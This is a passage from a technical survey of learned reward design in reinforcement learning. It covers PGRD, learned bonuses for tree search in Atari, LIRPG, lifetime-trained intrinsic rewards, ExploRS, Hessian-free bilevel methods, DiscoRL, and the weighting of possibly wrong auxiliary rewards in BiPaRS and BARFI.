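At depth zero, Q⁰ equals R, so the agent does not use its model. The surrogate reward directly scores each action, and PGRD becomes OLPOMDP with a softmax policy. The parameters of the "reward" are then ordinary policy parameters. At greater depths, the agent can use its model to predict the consequences of its actions, so it may not have to learn them by trial and error.

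If the model is wrong, a sufficiently flexible reward can cancel its errors. Let C(o,a) be any set of action scores the designer would like the agent to have, and set

R(o,a) = C(o,a) − γ Σₒ′ T(o′|o,a) max_b C(o′,b)

The second term is the future value that the model predicts, whether or not the prediction is correct. When the agent plans without a depth limit, it adds that value back, so the final scores are exactly C. Suppose an action should score 0.2, but the model wrongly predicts that it leads to a state worth 1. With γ = 0.95, an immediate reward of −0.75 gives the action the right score, because −0.75 + 0.95 = 0.2.

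This requires a separate reward parameter for every observation-action pair, which is impractical in a large environment. The result shows that a suitable reward exists, but gradient ascent may take a long time to find it or stop at a worse local optimum. A reward that corrects one model's errors can also mislead an agent with a different model.

### Experiments with foraging and a robot arm

Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested PGRD in a slightly modified version of the corridor world with the worms. Movements failed 10% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. In every experiment, they compared PGRD with the same agent without reward learning. They chose the step size and β separately for each planning depth, so the results are for a well-tuned version.

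In the first experiment, the agent saw the worm's location and learned an accurate model from experience. Results were averaged over 130 trials. The worm was never more than six steps away, so an agent with a planning depth of 6 did as well with the task reward as with a learned one. At every depth from 0 to 5, learning the reward significantly improved performance.

The researchers compared two families of rewards. The first was a table with a separate value for each observation and action (324 parameters, according to Sorg). With this table, agents of every depth approached the best possible performance. The second combined the task reward and a constant with two recency features, which measured how long ago the agent had visited its current cell and how long ago it had taken the same action there. This smaller family was not flexible enough for agents with a depth below 3, which never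 reached the optimum. Agents with depths of 3 to 5 reached it faster than they did with the table, because the recency features already provided a sensible way to explore and the algorithm had only a few weights to learn.

In a second experiment, the agent had a fixed, incorrect model with no walls between the corridors. The researchers used the full reward table and averaged results over 36 trials. They initialized the table with small random values because starting from the task reward led to very poor exploration. Agents of all depths eventually reached the optimum, consistent with the argument about wrong models, but learning took more than ten times as long as with the correct model. Learning was slower with deeper planning and fastest for the depth-zero agent, which ignored the model.

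In the third experiment, with 260 trials, the agent could see the worm only when they were on the same cell. The agent again learned a model that wrongly treated each observation as the whole state. With the task reward, it did worse when it planned than when it didn't. When PGRD adjusted the weights on the recency features, performance rose at every planning depth, slightly at depth zero and much more for agents that planned. Sorg also tried the reward table in this setting, but it performed poorly because it contains no information about where the agent has already looked.

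The last test used Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links that hangs from a fixed shoulder. The agent can apply torque only at the elbow, and it gets a reward of 1 each time it swings the tip to one arm's length above the shoulder. The agent had a perfect model, but the state is continuous and the swing takes too many steps to plan in full. PGRD learned weights for the joint angles, the joint speeds and the height of the tip. Averaged over 80 trials, PGRD with a planning depth of 6 did better than OLPOMDP, and both did better than agents that planned with the task reward alone.

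These experiments support learning a reward when a planner has a useful model but cannot look far enough ahead. When the model was badly wrong and the agent could learn action scores directly, planning with that model only added delay. All four tests are small, and none compares PGRD with policy-gradient methods other than OLPOMDP.

### Why a potential may not be enough

The computation needed to look ahead over every possible outcome grows exponentially with depth, so larger problems need a search that samples only some of the possibilities. UCT, a common algorithm of this kind, simulates a limited number of trajectories from the current state and scores each first action by the average return of the trajectories that began with it. During the simulations, it favours actions that have had high returns so far, but also gives some preference to those it has seldom tried.

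With potential-based shaping, the bonuses cancel except at the two ends of each trajectory the planner simulates. Every trajectory starts from the same state, so only the potential of the last state can affect the choice of action. Shaping is then equivalent to stopping the search at some depth and estimating the value of the position reached, as game-playing programs have long done.

If the planner examines every outcome up to that depth, the optimal value function is a perfect potential, and no other reward can do better. UCT makes another kind of error because its average for an action includes early simulations that chose bad actions afterward. A good first move can receive a low score because several of its simulated trajectories later fell into a pit. An estimate attached to the last state does little to correct this, but a general reward can change the return at any step of the trajectory.

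Sorg compared general rewards with potential-based rewards in random 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits, using UCT with 100 trajectories per decision. He used PGRD to train a set of agents with each kind of reward. He also tested potentials from a standard value-learning algorithm and from the exact optimal value function. The agents with general rewards came close to optimal behaviour at every search depth he tested and did better than the agents with potentials. The potentials became less effective as the search went deeper.

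To apply PGRD to UCT, Sorg had to approximate the gradient by treating the trajectories as fixed, even though changing the reward also changes which trajectories UCT simulates. The error disappears as the number of trajectories grows, but 100 trajectories is far from that limit.

### A bonus learned from the screen in Atari games

In all of these experiments, a person had chosen the features on which the reward depended. Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replaced them with a neural network that computes a bonus from the screen of an Atari video game. UCT plans with

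R(s,a;θ) = CNN(s,a;θ) + R_O(s,a)

where R_O is +1 when the game score rises, −1 when it falls and 0 otherwise. CNN stands for convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images. It receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels in shades of grey, and produces one bonus for each action.

For each decision, UCT simulated 100 trajectories of 100 frames each in a game emulator. The agent chose a new action every fourth frame, so each trajectory covered about 25 decisions. The search could not account for any reward or penalty beyond those 100 frames.

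The gradient passes from the agent's chosen action back through the search to the network. If UCT tried the first action b in n(b) of its trajectories, a bonus received h steps into one of them contributes γʰ/n(b) to the score of b. The algorithm can therefore calculate how much each simulated bonus raised or lowered the probability of the action the agent took, and then use backpropagation to work out how to adjust the network.

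The original PGRD sometimes made the network's parameters diverge because the gradient estimates were too noisy. Guo and colleagues therefore subtracted the task reward's running average, b̄, from the reward r at each step. The algorithm adds (r − b̄)z to a running total at each step and updates the network with that total at the end of an episode. With this change, a long stretch without points counts against the actions that came before it. The algorithm still learns nothing if the agent never scores, since r and b̄ are then both zero.

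The researchers trained a separate bonus for each of 25 games, for at most 5,000 rounds of play or a million steps, then kept it fixed for 20 test rounds. The bonus significantly improved the average score in 18 of the 25 games, and in four of them the score rose more than tenfold.

Computing the bonus took time that the agent could have spent on searching. A decision took about 300 milliseconds with the bonus and 200 without it. For a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues gave plain UCT either trajectories of 200 frames or 200 trajectories of the original length. Both options took slightly longer per decision than UCT with the bonus. In 15 of the 18 improved games, the bonus still beat the better of the two. In the remaining ten games, at least one of the larger searches scored higher than the bonus. The following average scores include two such games, Asterix and Up'n Down:

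| Game | Plain UCT | UCT with learned bonus | Deeper UCT | Wider UCT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Star Gunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Qbert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 | 4,967 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 103,351 | 109,083 | 144,410 |

Qbert shows how the bonus can make up for a short search. The player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge, but the fall takes many frames, during which the score does not change. In one position the researchers examined, the network had learned to give a negative bonus for the jump over the edge and positive bonuses for the other moves. In Ms. Pac-Man, it similarly discouraged the player from continuing towards an enemy. The penalty came at the moment of the mistake, so the search could avoid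 the loss of a life without looking far enough ahead to reach it.

The equal-time comparison counts only the time spent choosing actions during play. It leaves out the time spent training the bonus, a step plain UCT does not need. Guo and colleagues also chose the learning rate by its results on Qbert and Ms. Pac-Man, so the scores on those two games may be somewhat inflated. They did not test a learned estimate of the value of each trajectory's last state, which would have taken a similar amount of training. The Atari results therefore show that a learned bonus can improve play more than a larger search does, but not that it is the best use of the training time.

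## Learning a reward bonus through the agent's own learning updates

PGRD adjusts the reward of a planning agent, whose behaviour responds to a new reward at once. An actor-critic agent has no planner, so a bonus affects its behaviour only through learning updates, each of which changes its policy network slightly. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) showed how to train a bonus for such an agent. Its algorithm, LIRPG (learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient), treats the updated policy as a function of the bonus used in the update and calculates how a small change in the bonus would have changed that policy's task return. Researchers call this derivative a meta-gradient because it passes through a learning update.

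### One update to the policy, one to the bonus

From here on, θ again stands for the parameters of the policy. A second network with parameters η computes the bonus b(s,a). Each round of LIRPG has five steps:

1. **Play.** The agent plays an episode with the policy π_θ and records its states, actions and task rewards.

2. **Update the policy.** The return after each action includes both the task reward and the bonus, with a weight λ on the bonus:

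   Gₜ⁺ = Σᵢ≥ₜ γⁱ⁻ᵗ [ rᵢ + λ b(sᵢ,aᵢ) ]

   With a step size α, REINFORCE gives the new parameters

   θ′ = θ + α Σₜ Gₜ⁺ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)

3. **Judge the new policy by the task reward.** The algorithm estimates g, the direction in which a further change to θ′ would raise the task return. This estimate leaves out the bonus:

   g = Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π_θ′(aₜ|sₜ)

4. **Trace the update back to the bonus.** Only the bonus terms in θ′ depend on η, so

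   ∇_η θ′ = αλ Σₜ Σᵢ≥ₜ γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇_η b(sᵢ,aᵢ) ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)

5. **Update the bonus.** By the chain rule, the gradient of the task return with respect to η is the product of g and ∇_η θ′. The algorithm moves η a small step in that direction.

Step 4 treats the old parameters θ as fixed, although earlier bonuses affected them. The gradient therefore accounts for only the bonus's effect on a single update.

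Step 3 really calls for a new episode, played with the updated policy, which would double the amount of play. LIRPG reuses the first episode and corrects for the mismatch by importance sampling. If the update raised an action's probability from 0.50 to 0.55, the old episode contains that action too rarely, so the algorithm multiplies its contribution by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1. In general, the term for step t becomes

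Gₜ · ∇π_θ′(aₜ|sₜ) / π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)

This corrects the choice of each action separately. It ignores how the update changes both the agent's chance of reaching each state and its later actions, which affect the return. Both errors are small if the update is small.

The product in step 5 is easier to interpret from the point of view of a single bonus. The gradient of the bonus at step i is multiplied by the factor

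cᵢ = αλ Σₜ≤ᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ g · ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)

The dot product is positive if making the action aₜ more likely would raise the task return of the updated policy. The sum runs over every action up to step i, because a bonus at step i counts towards the return of all of them. So the bonus rises if making those actions more likely would, on balance, raise the task return, and falls if doing so would lower the task return.

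Take an agent that makes a single choice between two actions. Its policy is a softmax over two scores, and both probabilities start at ½. If the agent takes the first action, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the two scores is (½, −½). Let α = 0.1 and λ = 1, let the bonus start at zero, and let the task return be 1. The update raises the first action's probability to 0.525, and the factor on its bonus gradient is approximately

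0.1 × 1 × 1 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 0.05

With the importance-sampling correction, the exact value is 0.0499. If the task return is −1, the factor is about −0.05. If each action's bonus is a single adjustable number, updated with a step size of 1, the first action's bonus becomes about +0.05 or −0.05, depending on the return.

Here the bonus only copies the task reward, but in a longer task it can reward steps that earn nothing by themselves. Suppose an agent choosing at random among its three actions happens to complete the eleven-action run through the corridor with the key, and each state has its own scores. With the same α and λ, the factor is about 0.06 for a bonus on the first move and about 0.7 for one on the last, because a bonus at the door would strengthen all eleven actions, while a bonus on the first move would strengthen only that move. One success does not single out the pick-up.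 As with REINFORCE, singling it out takes many episodes or a good critic.

In practice, LIRPG uses two critics. One estimates the return from task reward plus bonus and is used to update the policy, while the other estimates the return from task reward alone and is used to update the bonus.

### Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on 15 Atari games. They chose games that A2C could play well but did not learn too quickly, so the experiment tests whether a bonus speeds up ordinary learning, not whether it helps when rewards are extremely rare. They trained each agent in five runs of 50 million steps. The agent with the learned bonus scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them, measured relative to human scores.

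That comparison favours LIRPG because the researchers tried six values of λ and four values of another coefficient and reported the best result for each game, while plain A2C kept its default settings. They also compared LIRPG with A2C plus a constant bonus of 0.01 per step, which rewards the agent for staying alive. They chose that value on two games and used it for all 15. LIRPG did better than A2C with this bonus on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

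To check whether the learned bonus was only a fixed preference for certain buttons, the researchers froze the trained networks and recorded another 100,000 steps of play. The bonus for most actions varied widely, so it depended on what was on the screen.

The second set of experiments used five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with PPO as the learning algorithm. The robots normally earn task reward at every step, but the researchers delayed it by accumulating the reward and delivering it every 10, 20 or 40 steps. With a 20-step delay, the learned bonus significantly improved average performance over ten runs of a million steps on four of the robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid) and reduced it on the fifth, Ant. These results are more convincing than the Atari scores because LIRPG used the same settings for all five robots.

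A further test trained the policy on the bonus alone and used the task reward only to train the bonus. Performance was similar to training on both rewards for three robots, worse for Hopper and better for HalfCheetah. A constant bonus for staying alive could not have produced these results, since it gives a robot no reason to move forward. The learned bonus evidently contained much of the information in the task reward, and it provided that information at every step.

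### A reward trained over whole lifetimes

LIRPG learns a bonus for one agent on one task, and the bonus may no longer suit the agent if it starts again from scratch. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) trains a reward to be useful throughout the learning of any new agent. It defines a lifetime as a long series of episodes that begins with a random policy and a task drawn from a distribution. The policy carries over between episodes but is reset at the start of each lifetime. Only the learned reward carries over between lifetimes, and training adjusts it to maximise the total discounted task reward of a lifetime.

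In this set-up, the learned reward replaces the task reward in the policy's updates. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of its inputs, computes the learned reward from every state, action, task reward and episode ending in the agent's history. The reward for entering a room can therefore depend on whether the agent has been there before, even in an earlier episode.

The meta-gradient has the same form as in LIRPG, except that the parameters at time t depend on the learned reward through all the updates up to then:

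∇_η J = E[ Gₜ^life ∇ log π_θₜ(aₜ|sₜ) ∇_η θₜ ]

Here Gₜ^life is the task return over the rest of the lifetime. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to differentiate through, so the researchers differentiated through only five. They trained another recurrent network to estimate the task return over the remainder of the lifetime, and added this estimate to the rewards observed during those five updates. An action can then get credit for a benefit that arrives long after the fifth update.

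Zheng and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, called Empty Rooms, the agent looks for an invisible goal somewhere in four rooms. The goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and then moves. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return straight to it in later episodes. A count-based novelty bonus kept drawing the agent elsewhere after it had found the goal.

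Another world contains three objects, and touching any of them ends the episode. Each object's value is fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes but varies between lifetimes, from −1 to 1 for A, from −0.5 to 0 for B and from 0 to 0.5 for C. The best strategy is to try A and C once each, then always choose the better one. The learned reward led new agents to do almost exactly this, and it discouraged them from touching B throughout each lifetime.

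In a variant with lifetimes of 1,000 episodes, A and C were worth 1 and −1 and swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for whichever one the agent currently preferred. The policy became more random, and the agent adapted faster after the swap.

In a fourth world, the agent had to collect a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally.

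Both the memory and the long horizon mattered. When the reward network received only the current step, performance dropped in all four worlds. Training the network to maximise the return of single episodes instead of lifetimes lowered performance in every world except Empty Rooms. Trying object A may end the episode with a loss, so an objective that counts only that episode penalises the attempt, even though the agent needs the information.

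The ordinary agents in these comparisons started with no knowledge of the worlds, whereas the learned reward had already received 200,000 updates, with 64 lifetimes running in parallel. In Empty Rooms, this training took roughly half a billion steps of experience, while a single lifetime lasts at most 20,000 steps. The method makes sense when many agents will later use the same reward.

Those later agents can differ from the ones used to learn the reward. Agents learned successfully with the reward from the three-object world when their controls were reversed, when they had four additional diagonal moves, and when they used Q-learning instead of an actor-critic algorithm. The researchers attribute the first two results to the fact that the reward depends on changes in the agent's state, not on the actions that caused them.

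They also compared it with two methods that transfer a policy. MAML learns starting parameters that a few updates can adapt to a new task, and RL² trains a recurrent policy that adapts using its memory of the lifetime so far. With the original controls, RL² did better than the learned reward, because its policy could already navigate on the first episode. Both policies did poorly when the controls were reversed.

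### Before the first task reward

In the two-action example, a task return of zero makes the factor on the bonus gradient zero. LIRPG therefore cannot help an agent that has never earned a task reward. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, addressed this with ExploRS, which trains the agent on a sum of three terms:

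R̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + R_φ(s,a) + B(s)

R is the task reward, R_φ is a learned bonus with parameters φ, and B is a count-based bonus that shrinks as the agent returns to the same group of states. B leads the agent to new states before it has received any task reward. Once the agent has received some, R_φ can direct it back to where it found that reward.

ExploRS uses a simpler update for the learned bonus than LIRPG. For each step of a recorded episode, it changes φ in the direction

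π(a|s) · [ G − V(s) ] · ∇_φ [ R_φ(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) R_φ(s,b) ]

where G is the task return that followed and V(s) is a critic's estimate of it. If an action turned out better than the critic's estimate, its bonus rises relative to the average bonus in that state. With two equally likely actions, separate bonuses and a return 1 above the estimate, the chosen action's bonus rises by a quarter of the step size and the other's falls by the same amount. The formula needs the policy's probabilities but not its gradient, so it also works with Q-learning. To derive it, Devidze and colleagues replaced the real agent with an idealised one that judges actions by their immediate reward and has separate scores for every state. For other agents it is only an approximation.

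They proved how much the combination can help in a chain of states. The agent starts in the chain with n₁ states to its right and n₂ to its left, and earns a reward only by walking off the right-hand end. For a simplified learner, the number of steps needed to learn the best policy is as follows:

| Training reward | Steps needed | With n₁ = 20, n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---:|
| Task reward only | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | 524,288 |
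| Task reward and learned bonus | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | 524,288 |
| Task reward and count-based bonus | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| All three | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | 62 |

The learned bonus does not change the lower bound until something else leads the agent to the reward, but after that it saves most of the remaining time.

The experiments used a chain of this size with some random movement, a grid of four rooms, and a line on which the agent must choose the one correct key out of ten before going to the goal. Each task also had a version with a distracting reward of 0.01, compared with 1 for the goal. ExploRS learned better than all the other methods tested, including versions with only one of the two bonuses. On the key task with the distraction, the learned bonus without the exploration term did worse than no bonus at all, because the agent often found the small reward first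 and the bonus then made it harder for the agent to leave that reward.

ExploRS was also compared with a method labelled LIRPG, but this adaptation did not differentiate through the agent's updates, so the result is weak evidence about the original algorithm. All three tasks are small. Devidze and colleagues leave tests in more complex environments and an analysis of speed and stability to future work. Stability is a concern because the agent's reward keeps changing while it learns. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, raises the same issue for rewards that a teacher adapts to the agent's current policy.

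### What a short gradient misses

Even after the agent has found some reward, differentiating through only a few updates can change the bonus in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent regularly collects an apple worth 0.1 near its starting point and has almost stopped entering a corridor that leads to a door worth 1. A bonus for entering the corridor would eventually increase the agent's reward, but the agent would first miss apples for many updates while it learned to fetch the key to the door. A gradient through one update reflects only the missed apples, so it lowers the bonus. The method is therefore biased towards bonuses that help soon.

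The lifetime value network in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* corrects part of this bias by counting the later benefits of actions the agent takes during the five updates. The gradient still omits the current reward's effect on the policy's parameters hundreds of updates later. The paper's ablations changed the objective and the input to the reward network, so they do not measure how much truncating the gradient after five updates reduces performance.

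A longer chain of policy updates takes more computation because the meta-gradient has to differentiate the gradient inside each update. The computer also has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every update.

### Avoiding second derivatives

Instead of following the agent's learning step by step, an algorithm can consider where the learning would end. This gives a bilevel problem: the upper level chooses a reward, and the lower level finds the best policy for it. Let J_η(θ) be the policy's return under the reward with parameters η, and let J(θ) be its task return. At the best policy for that reward, the gradient of the task return with respect to η is

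−∇²_ηθ J_η · (∇²_θθ J_η)⁻¹ · ∇_θ J

This formula does not favour quick benefits, because it assumes that the agent has finished learning. The matrix in the middle, called the Hessian, holds a second derivative for every pair of policy parameters. For a policy with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, which the algorithm would have to estimate from noisy experience.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the Hessian by training two policies. Their method allows a range of upper-level objectives. If the objective is the task return, the first policy maximises the surrogate return J_η, and the second maximises J_η + wJ, where w is a small positive number. The second policy therefore leans slightly towards the task. With a step size ζ, the reward's parameters change by

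(ζ/w) [ ∇_η r_η(s₂,a₂) − ∇_η r_η(s₁,a₁) ]

where (s₁,a₁) and (s₂,a₂) are a state and action sampled from each policy. The reward rises for what the second policy does and falls for what the first does. In the corridor, if the second policy picks up the key more often, the reward for picking it up increases. As w shrinks, the estimate approaches the exact gradient, and it uses only first derivatives.

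Earlier methods of this type usually trained the policies almost to completion before each change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues update everything together, with the smallest steps for the reward. They also give both policies a small extra reward for randomness, which makes the best policy unique, and gradually reduce this extra reward to zero. They prove that the method converges to a stationary point of the original problem, where the gradient is zero. This point may not be the best reward overall.

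The guaranteed rate is slow: after k iterations, the bound on the squared size of the gradient shrinks as k^(−1/10), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many iterations. If the reward for randomness stays constant, the rate improves to k^(−1/3) and halving the bound takes eight times as many iterations, but the method solves a slightly different problem.

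The proof covers a finite number of states and actions, with a separate policy score for each state-action pair. It assumes that the Hessian is always invertible. As stated, this assumption cannot hold for such a policy, because adding the same number to all the scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged, which makes the Hessian singular. Fixing one score per state would remove this source of singularity.

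The researchers tested the algorithm on placing a goal in a 10 × 10 grid and on training a small language model to write cheerful tweets, and the algorithm found substantially better solutions than comparable methods. Neither task involved learning a bonus for an agent with rare or delayed rewards, so it is still unclear whether the method would improve on LIRPG in the settings LIRPG was designed for.

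### Learning the update rule itself

A learned bonus changes one input to a human-designed update rule, but meta-gradients can also train the rule itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) learned a complete rule, including what the agent should predict about its future. DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025, *Nature*) developed this idea on a much larger scale.

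Each DiscoRL agent produces a policy and a set of predictions, some of which, unlike a critic's, have no meaning assigned in advance. A separate meta-network uses the agent's predictions and rewards to compute the loss for the agent's next update. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel in different environments, all using the same meta-network. DiscoRL uses the meta-gradient to change the meta-network so that the agents perform better after their updates. It computes this gradient with the same chain rule as LIRPG, but learns the whole loss instead of a reward bonus.

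The team used several engineering techniques to make the calculation feasible. One was gradient checkpointing, which saves only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others when they are needed.

The team trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of quite different games. They trained a second rule, Disco103, on all three collections, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The learned rules beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks, and they improved as the team added more and harder training environments. The researchers also found that some of the invented predictions anticipated large rewards and changes in the policy's randomness some time before they occurred.

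DiscoRL does not isolate the value of a learned bonus, because its meta-network changes everything about the update at once. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to find such an update rule, including evolutionary search and having a language model propose the algorithm as code. Unlike meta-gradients, these two methods need only a score for each candidate, so they don't require differentiating through the agent's learning.

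## Learning how far to trust an auxiliary reward that may be wrong

LIRPG learns its bonus from scratch, but a designer usually has some idea of what to reward, such as riding towards the goal. This idea, called the auxiliary reward in this section, may be partly or wholly wrong. Turning it into a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent still gives it full weight while learning. Another option is to learn from the task returns how much weight to give it.

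Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, set this up as a problem with two levels, which they call BiPaRS. The designer supplies the auxiliary reward f(s,a), and a network with parameters η gives it a weight z(s,a). The inner level trains the policy on

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a) f(s,a)

where r is the task reward. The outer level adjusts η to raise the task return of the resulting policy. A weight of zero switches the hint off, a weight above 1 amplifies it, and a negative weight turns a bonus into a penalty. The weight can differ between states, so the agent can follow the hint in one place and ignore it in another. Where f is zero, no weight makes any difference.

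### Three ways to estimate the outer gradient

Hu and colleagues show that the gradient of the task return has the familiar policy-gradient form

∇_η J = E[ ∇_η log π(a|s) · q(s,a) ]

with q the action's value under the task reward alone. The difficult part is ∇_η log π(a|s), because the weights affect the policy only through training. The paper offers three approximations.

**Explicit mapping** feeds the weights into the policy network as an extra input, so that backpropagation can compute the derivative directly. This option takes the least computation, but the derivative measures how the current network responds to a change in that input, not how training with different weights would change the network. The derivative helps only if the network has already learned a sensible response to changes in the weights.

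**Meta-gradient learning** differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does, but with zf as the bonus, so the factor on each weight's gradient is LIRPG's factor multiplied by f. In the earlier example with two actions and a task return of 1, LIRPG's factor was 0.05. If the hint f is 0.1 for the chosen action, the new factor is +0.005 and the weight rises. If f is −0.1, the factor is −0.005 and the weight falls. A weight below zero turns the penalty into a bonus. With N samples, n policy parameters and m weight parameters, computation grows as N(n + m).

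**Incremental meta-gradient learning** also counts the effect of the weights on earlier updates. It stores a matrix D, which holds the derivative of every policy parameter with respect to every weight parameter, and revises it after each update:

D ← (I + α Σᵢ q̃ᵢ ∇²_θ log πᵢ) D + α Σᵢ ∇_θ log πᵢ ∇_η q̃ᵢ

Here q̃ is the action's value under r̃. The first term carries the earlier effects forward, and the second adds the effect of the new update. The second derivatives make this the most computationally demanding method, and Hu and colleagues give its computational complexity as Nn³. They suggest approximating the second derivatives or leaving them out.

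### Helpful, harmful and random hints

The main tests used CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary reward was 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, which helps to straighten it. The agent learned with PPO, and all weights started at 1. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

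With this helpful hint, the learned weights did little better than simply adding it to the reward. When the agent could choose only from a fixed set of pushes, PPO levelled off at about 170 steps without the hint, and every method that used the hint came close to 200. The differences were small when the agent could vary the force continuously.

The researchers then reversed the hint, so that the agent lost 0.1 for each helpful push. Adding this reward directly kept performance low throughout training, as did dynamic potential-based advice, an earlier method that learns a potential from any given reward. With continuous forces, the two meta-gradient methods reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without any hint, while explicit mapping reached 130. With the fixed set of pushes, the meta-gradient methods did better than PPO alone. The weights had turned negative, and new policies trained with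 those weights from the start learned even faster.

A reversed hint is easy to correct because multiplying it by −1 recovers the original. A baseline with a single weight for the whole task learned faster than all the other methods, whether the hint was helpful or reversed. Hu and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the hint was correct when the pole leaned right and reversed when it leaned left. The single-weight baseline lost its advantage, and the methods with a separate weight for each state did best.

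Hints drawn at random between −1 and 1 were harder to correct. The best scores were about 170 steps with continuous forces and 150 with the fixed set of pushes. These were better than the scores from adding the random hints directly, but worse than those from PPO without hints.

In CartPole, every failed episode also provides evidence against a bad hint. If the task gave reward only for success, a harmful hint with an initial weight of 1 could keep the agent from succeeding, and without a success the agent would have no evidence for correcting that weight.

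The second set of tests used five MuJoCo robots. The auxiliary reward was positive when the average joint torque was below 0.25 and negative when it was above. Keeping torque low tends to conflict with moving well. On Hopper, the two meta-gradient methods scored far higher than the alternatives over ten runs. With these two methods, torque first fell, as the auxiliary reward encouraged, and then rose again. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the auxiliary reward made the tasks harder and that their scores may not match those of the best available methods.

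### Learning the rest of the reward and the discount

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the outer level change more than the weight on the hint. Their method, BARFI, trains the policy on

r_η(s,a) = φ₁(s,a) + φ₂(s) r(s,a) + φ₃(s) f(s,a)

The first term is a learned bonus like LIRPG's, and the other two weight the task reward and the auxiliary reward. BARFI also learns the discount factor γ′ used in training. The outer level maximises J − λγ′, where J is the trained policy's task return and λ is a positive constant.

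The penalty on γ′ favours rewards that identify good actions immediately. With γ′ = 0, an agent in the corridor with the key would consider only its next reward, so it would reach the door only if each useful step earned more than the alternatives. A reward of −1 everywhere except at the goal arrives at every step, but away from the goal it is the same whichever way the agent moves.

A flexible reward can also compensate for faults in the learning algorithm. The usual policy-gradient update leaves out a factor of γᵗ that belongs in the gradient of the discounted return. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for any given policy, some reward and discount factor would restore the correct update. That reward depends on the policy's action values, so it would have to change as the policy improves. The proof also does not show that BARFI would find this reward.

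To calculate the outer gradient, BARFI assumes that the inner training has converged. This gives the same kind of formula as the bilevel methods in the previous section, including the inverse of the Hessian H. BARFI approximates the inverse with a matrix version of the geometric series:

H⁻¹ ≈ c Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ (I − cH)ⁱ

where c is a small constant. The algorithm only has to multiply a vector by H repeatedly, which it can do without storing the matrix, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The experiments used n = 5. In a direction where cH is 0.5, those six terms recover 98% of the true inverse. Where cH is 0.01, they recover only 6%.

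The inner training does not fully converge either. BARFI makes 15 policy updates on stored episodes between changes to the reward, starting each time from the previous policy. In most of the tests it also penalises large policy parameters. Without such a penalty, a small change in the reward often leaves the best policy unchanged, so the outer gradient is zero. The penalty may also make the solution worse, since Zeng and colleagues found that a fixed reward for randomness in the inner problem generally gave suboptimal solutions to the original problem. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still unresolved how quickly a reward can change without destabilising the learner.

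Gupta and colleagues tested good and bad auxiliary rewards in CartPole and MountainCar. In CartPole, where the best score was 500, the good auxiliary reward was 5 for choosing the same action as a well-tuned controller and −1 otherwise. The bad one reversed both signs. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and earns a task reward of 1 at the top. One auxiliary reward encouraged pushing in the direction of motion, a good strategy, and the other encouraged speed, which is only loosely related to success.

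| Task and hint | BARFI | Hint added directly | Hint used as a potential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CartPole, good | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| CartPole, bad | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar, direction of motion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

In CartPole, BARFI lost a little performance when the auxiliary reward was good but avoided failure when it was bad. In a grid world, the agent received 100 for reaching the goal and an auxiliary reward of 50 for each visit to the centre. REINFORCE learned to circle the centre when the auxiliary reward was added directly, whereas BARFI learned a weight that turned the 50 into a penalty. In another version, the auxiliary reward was wrong near the start and right near the goal, and BARFI cancelled it only near the start.

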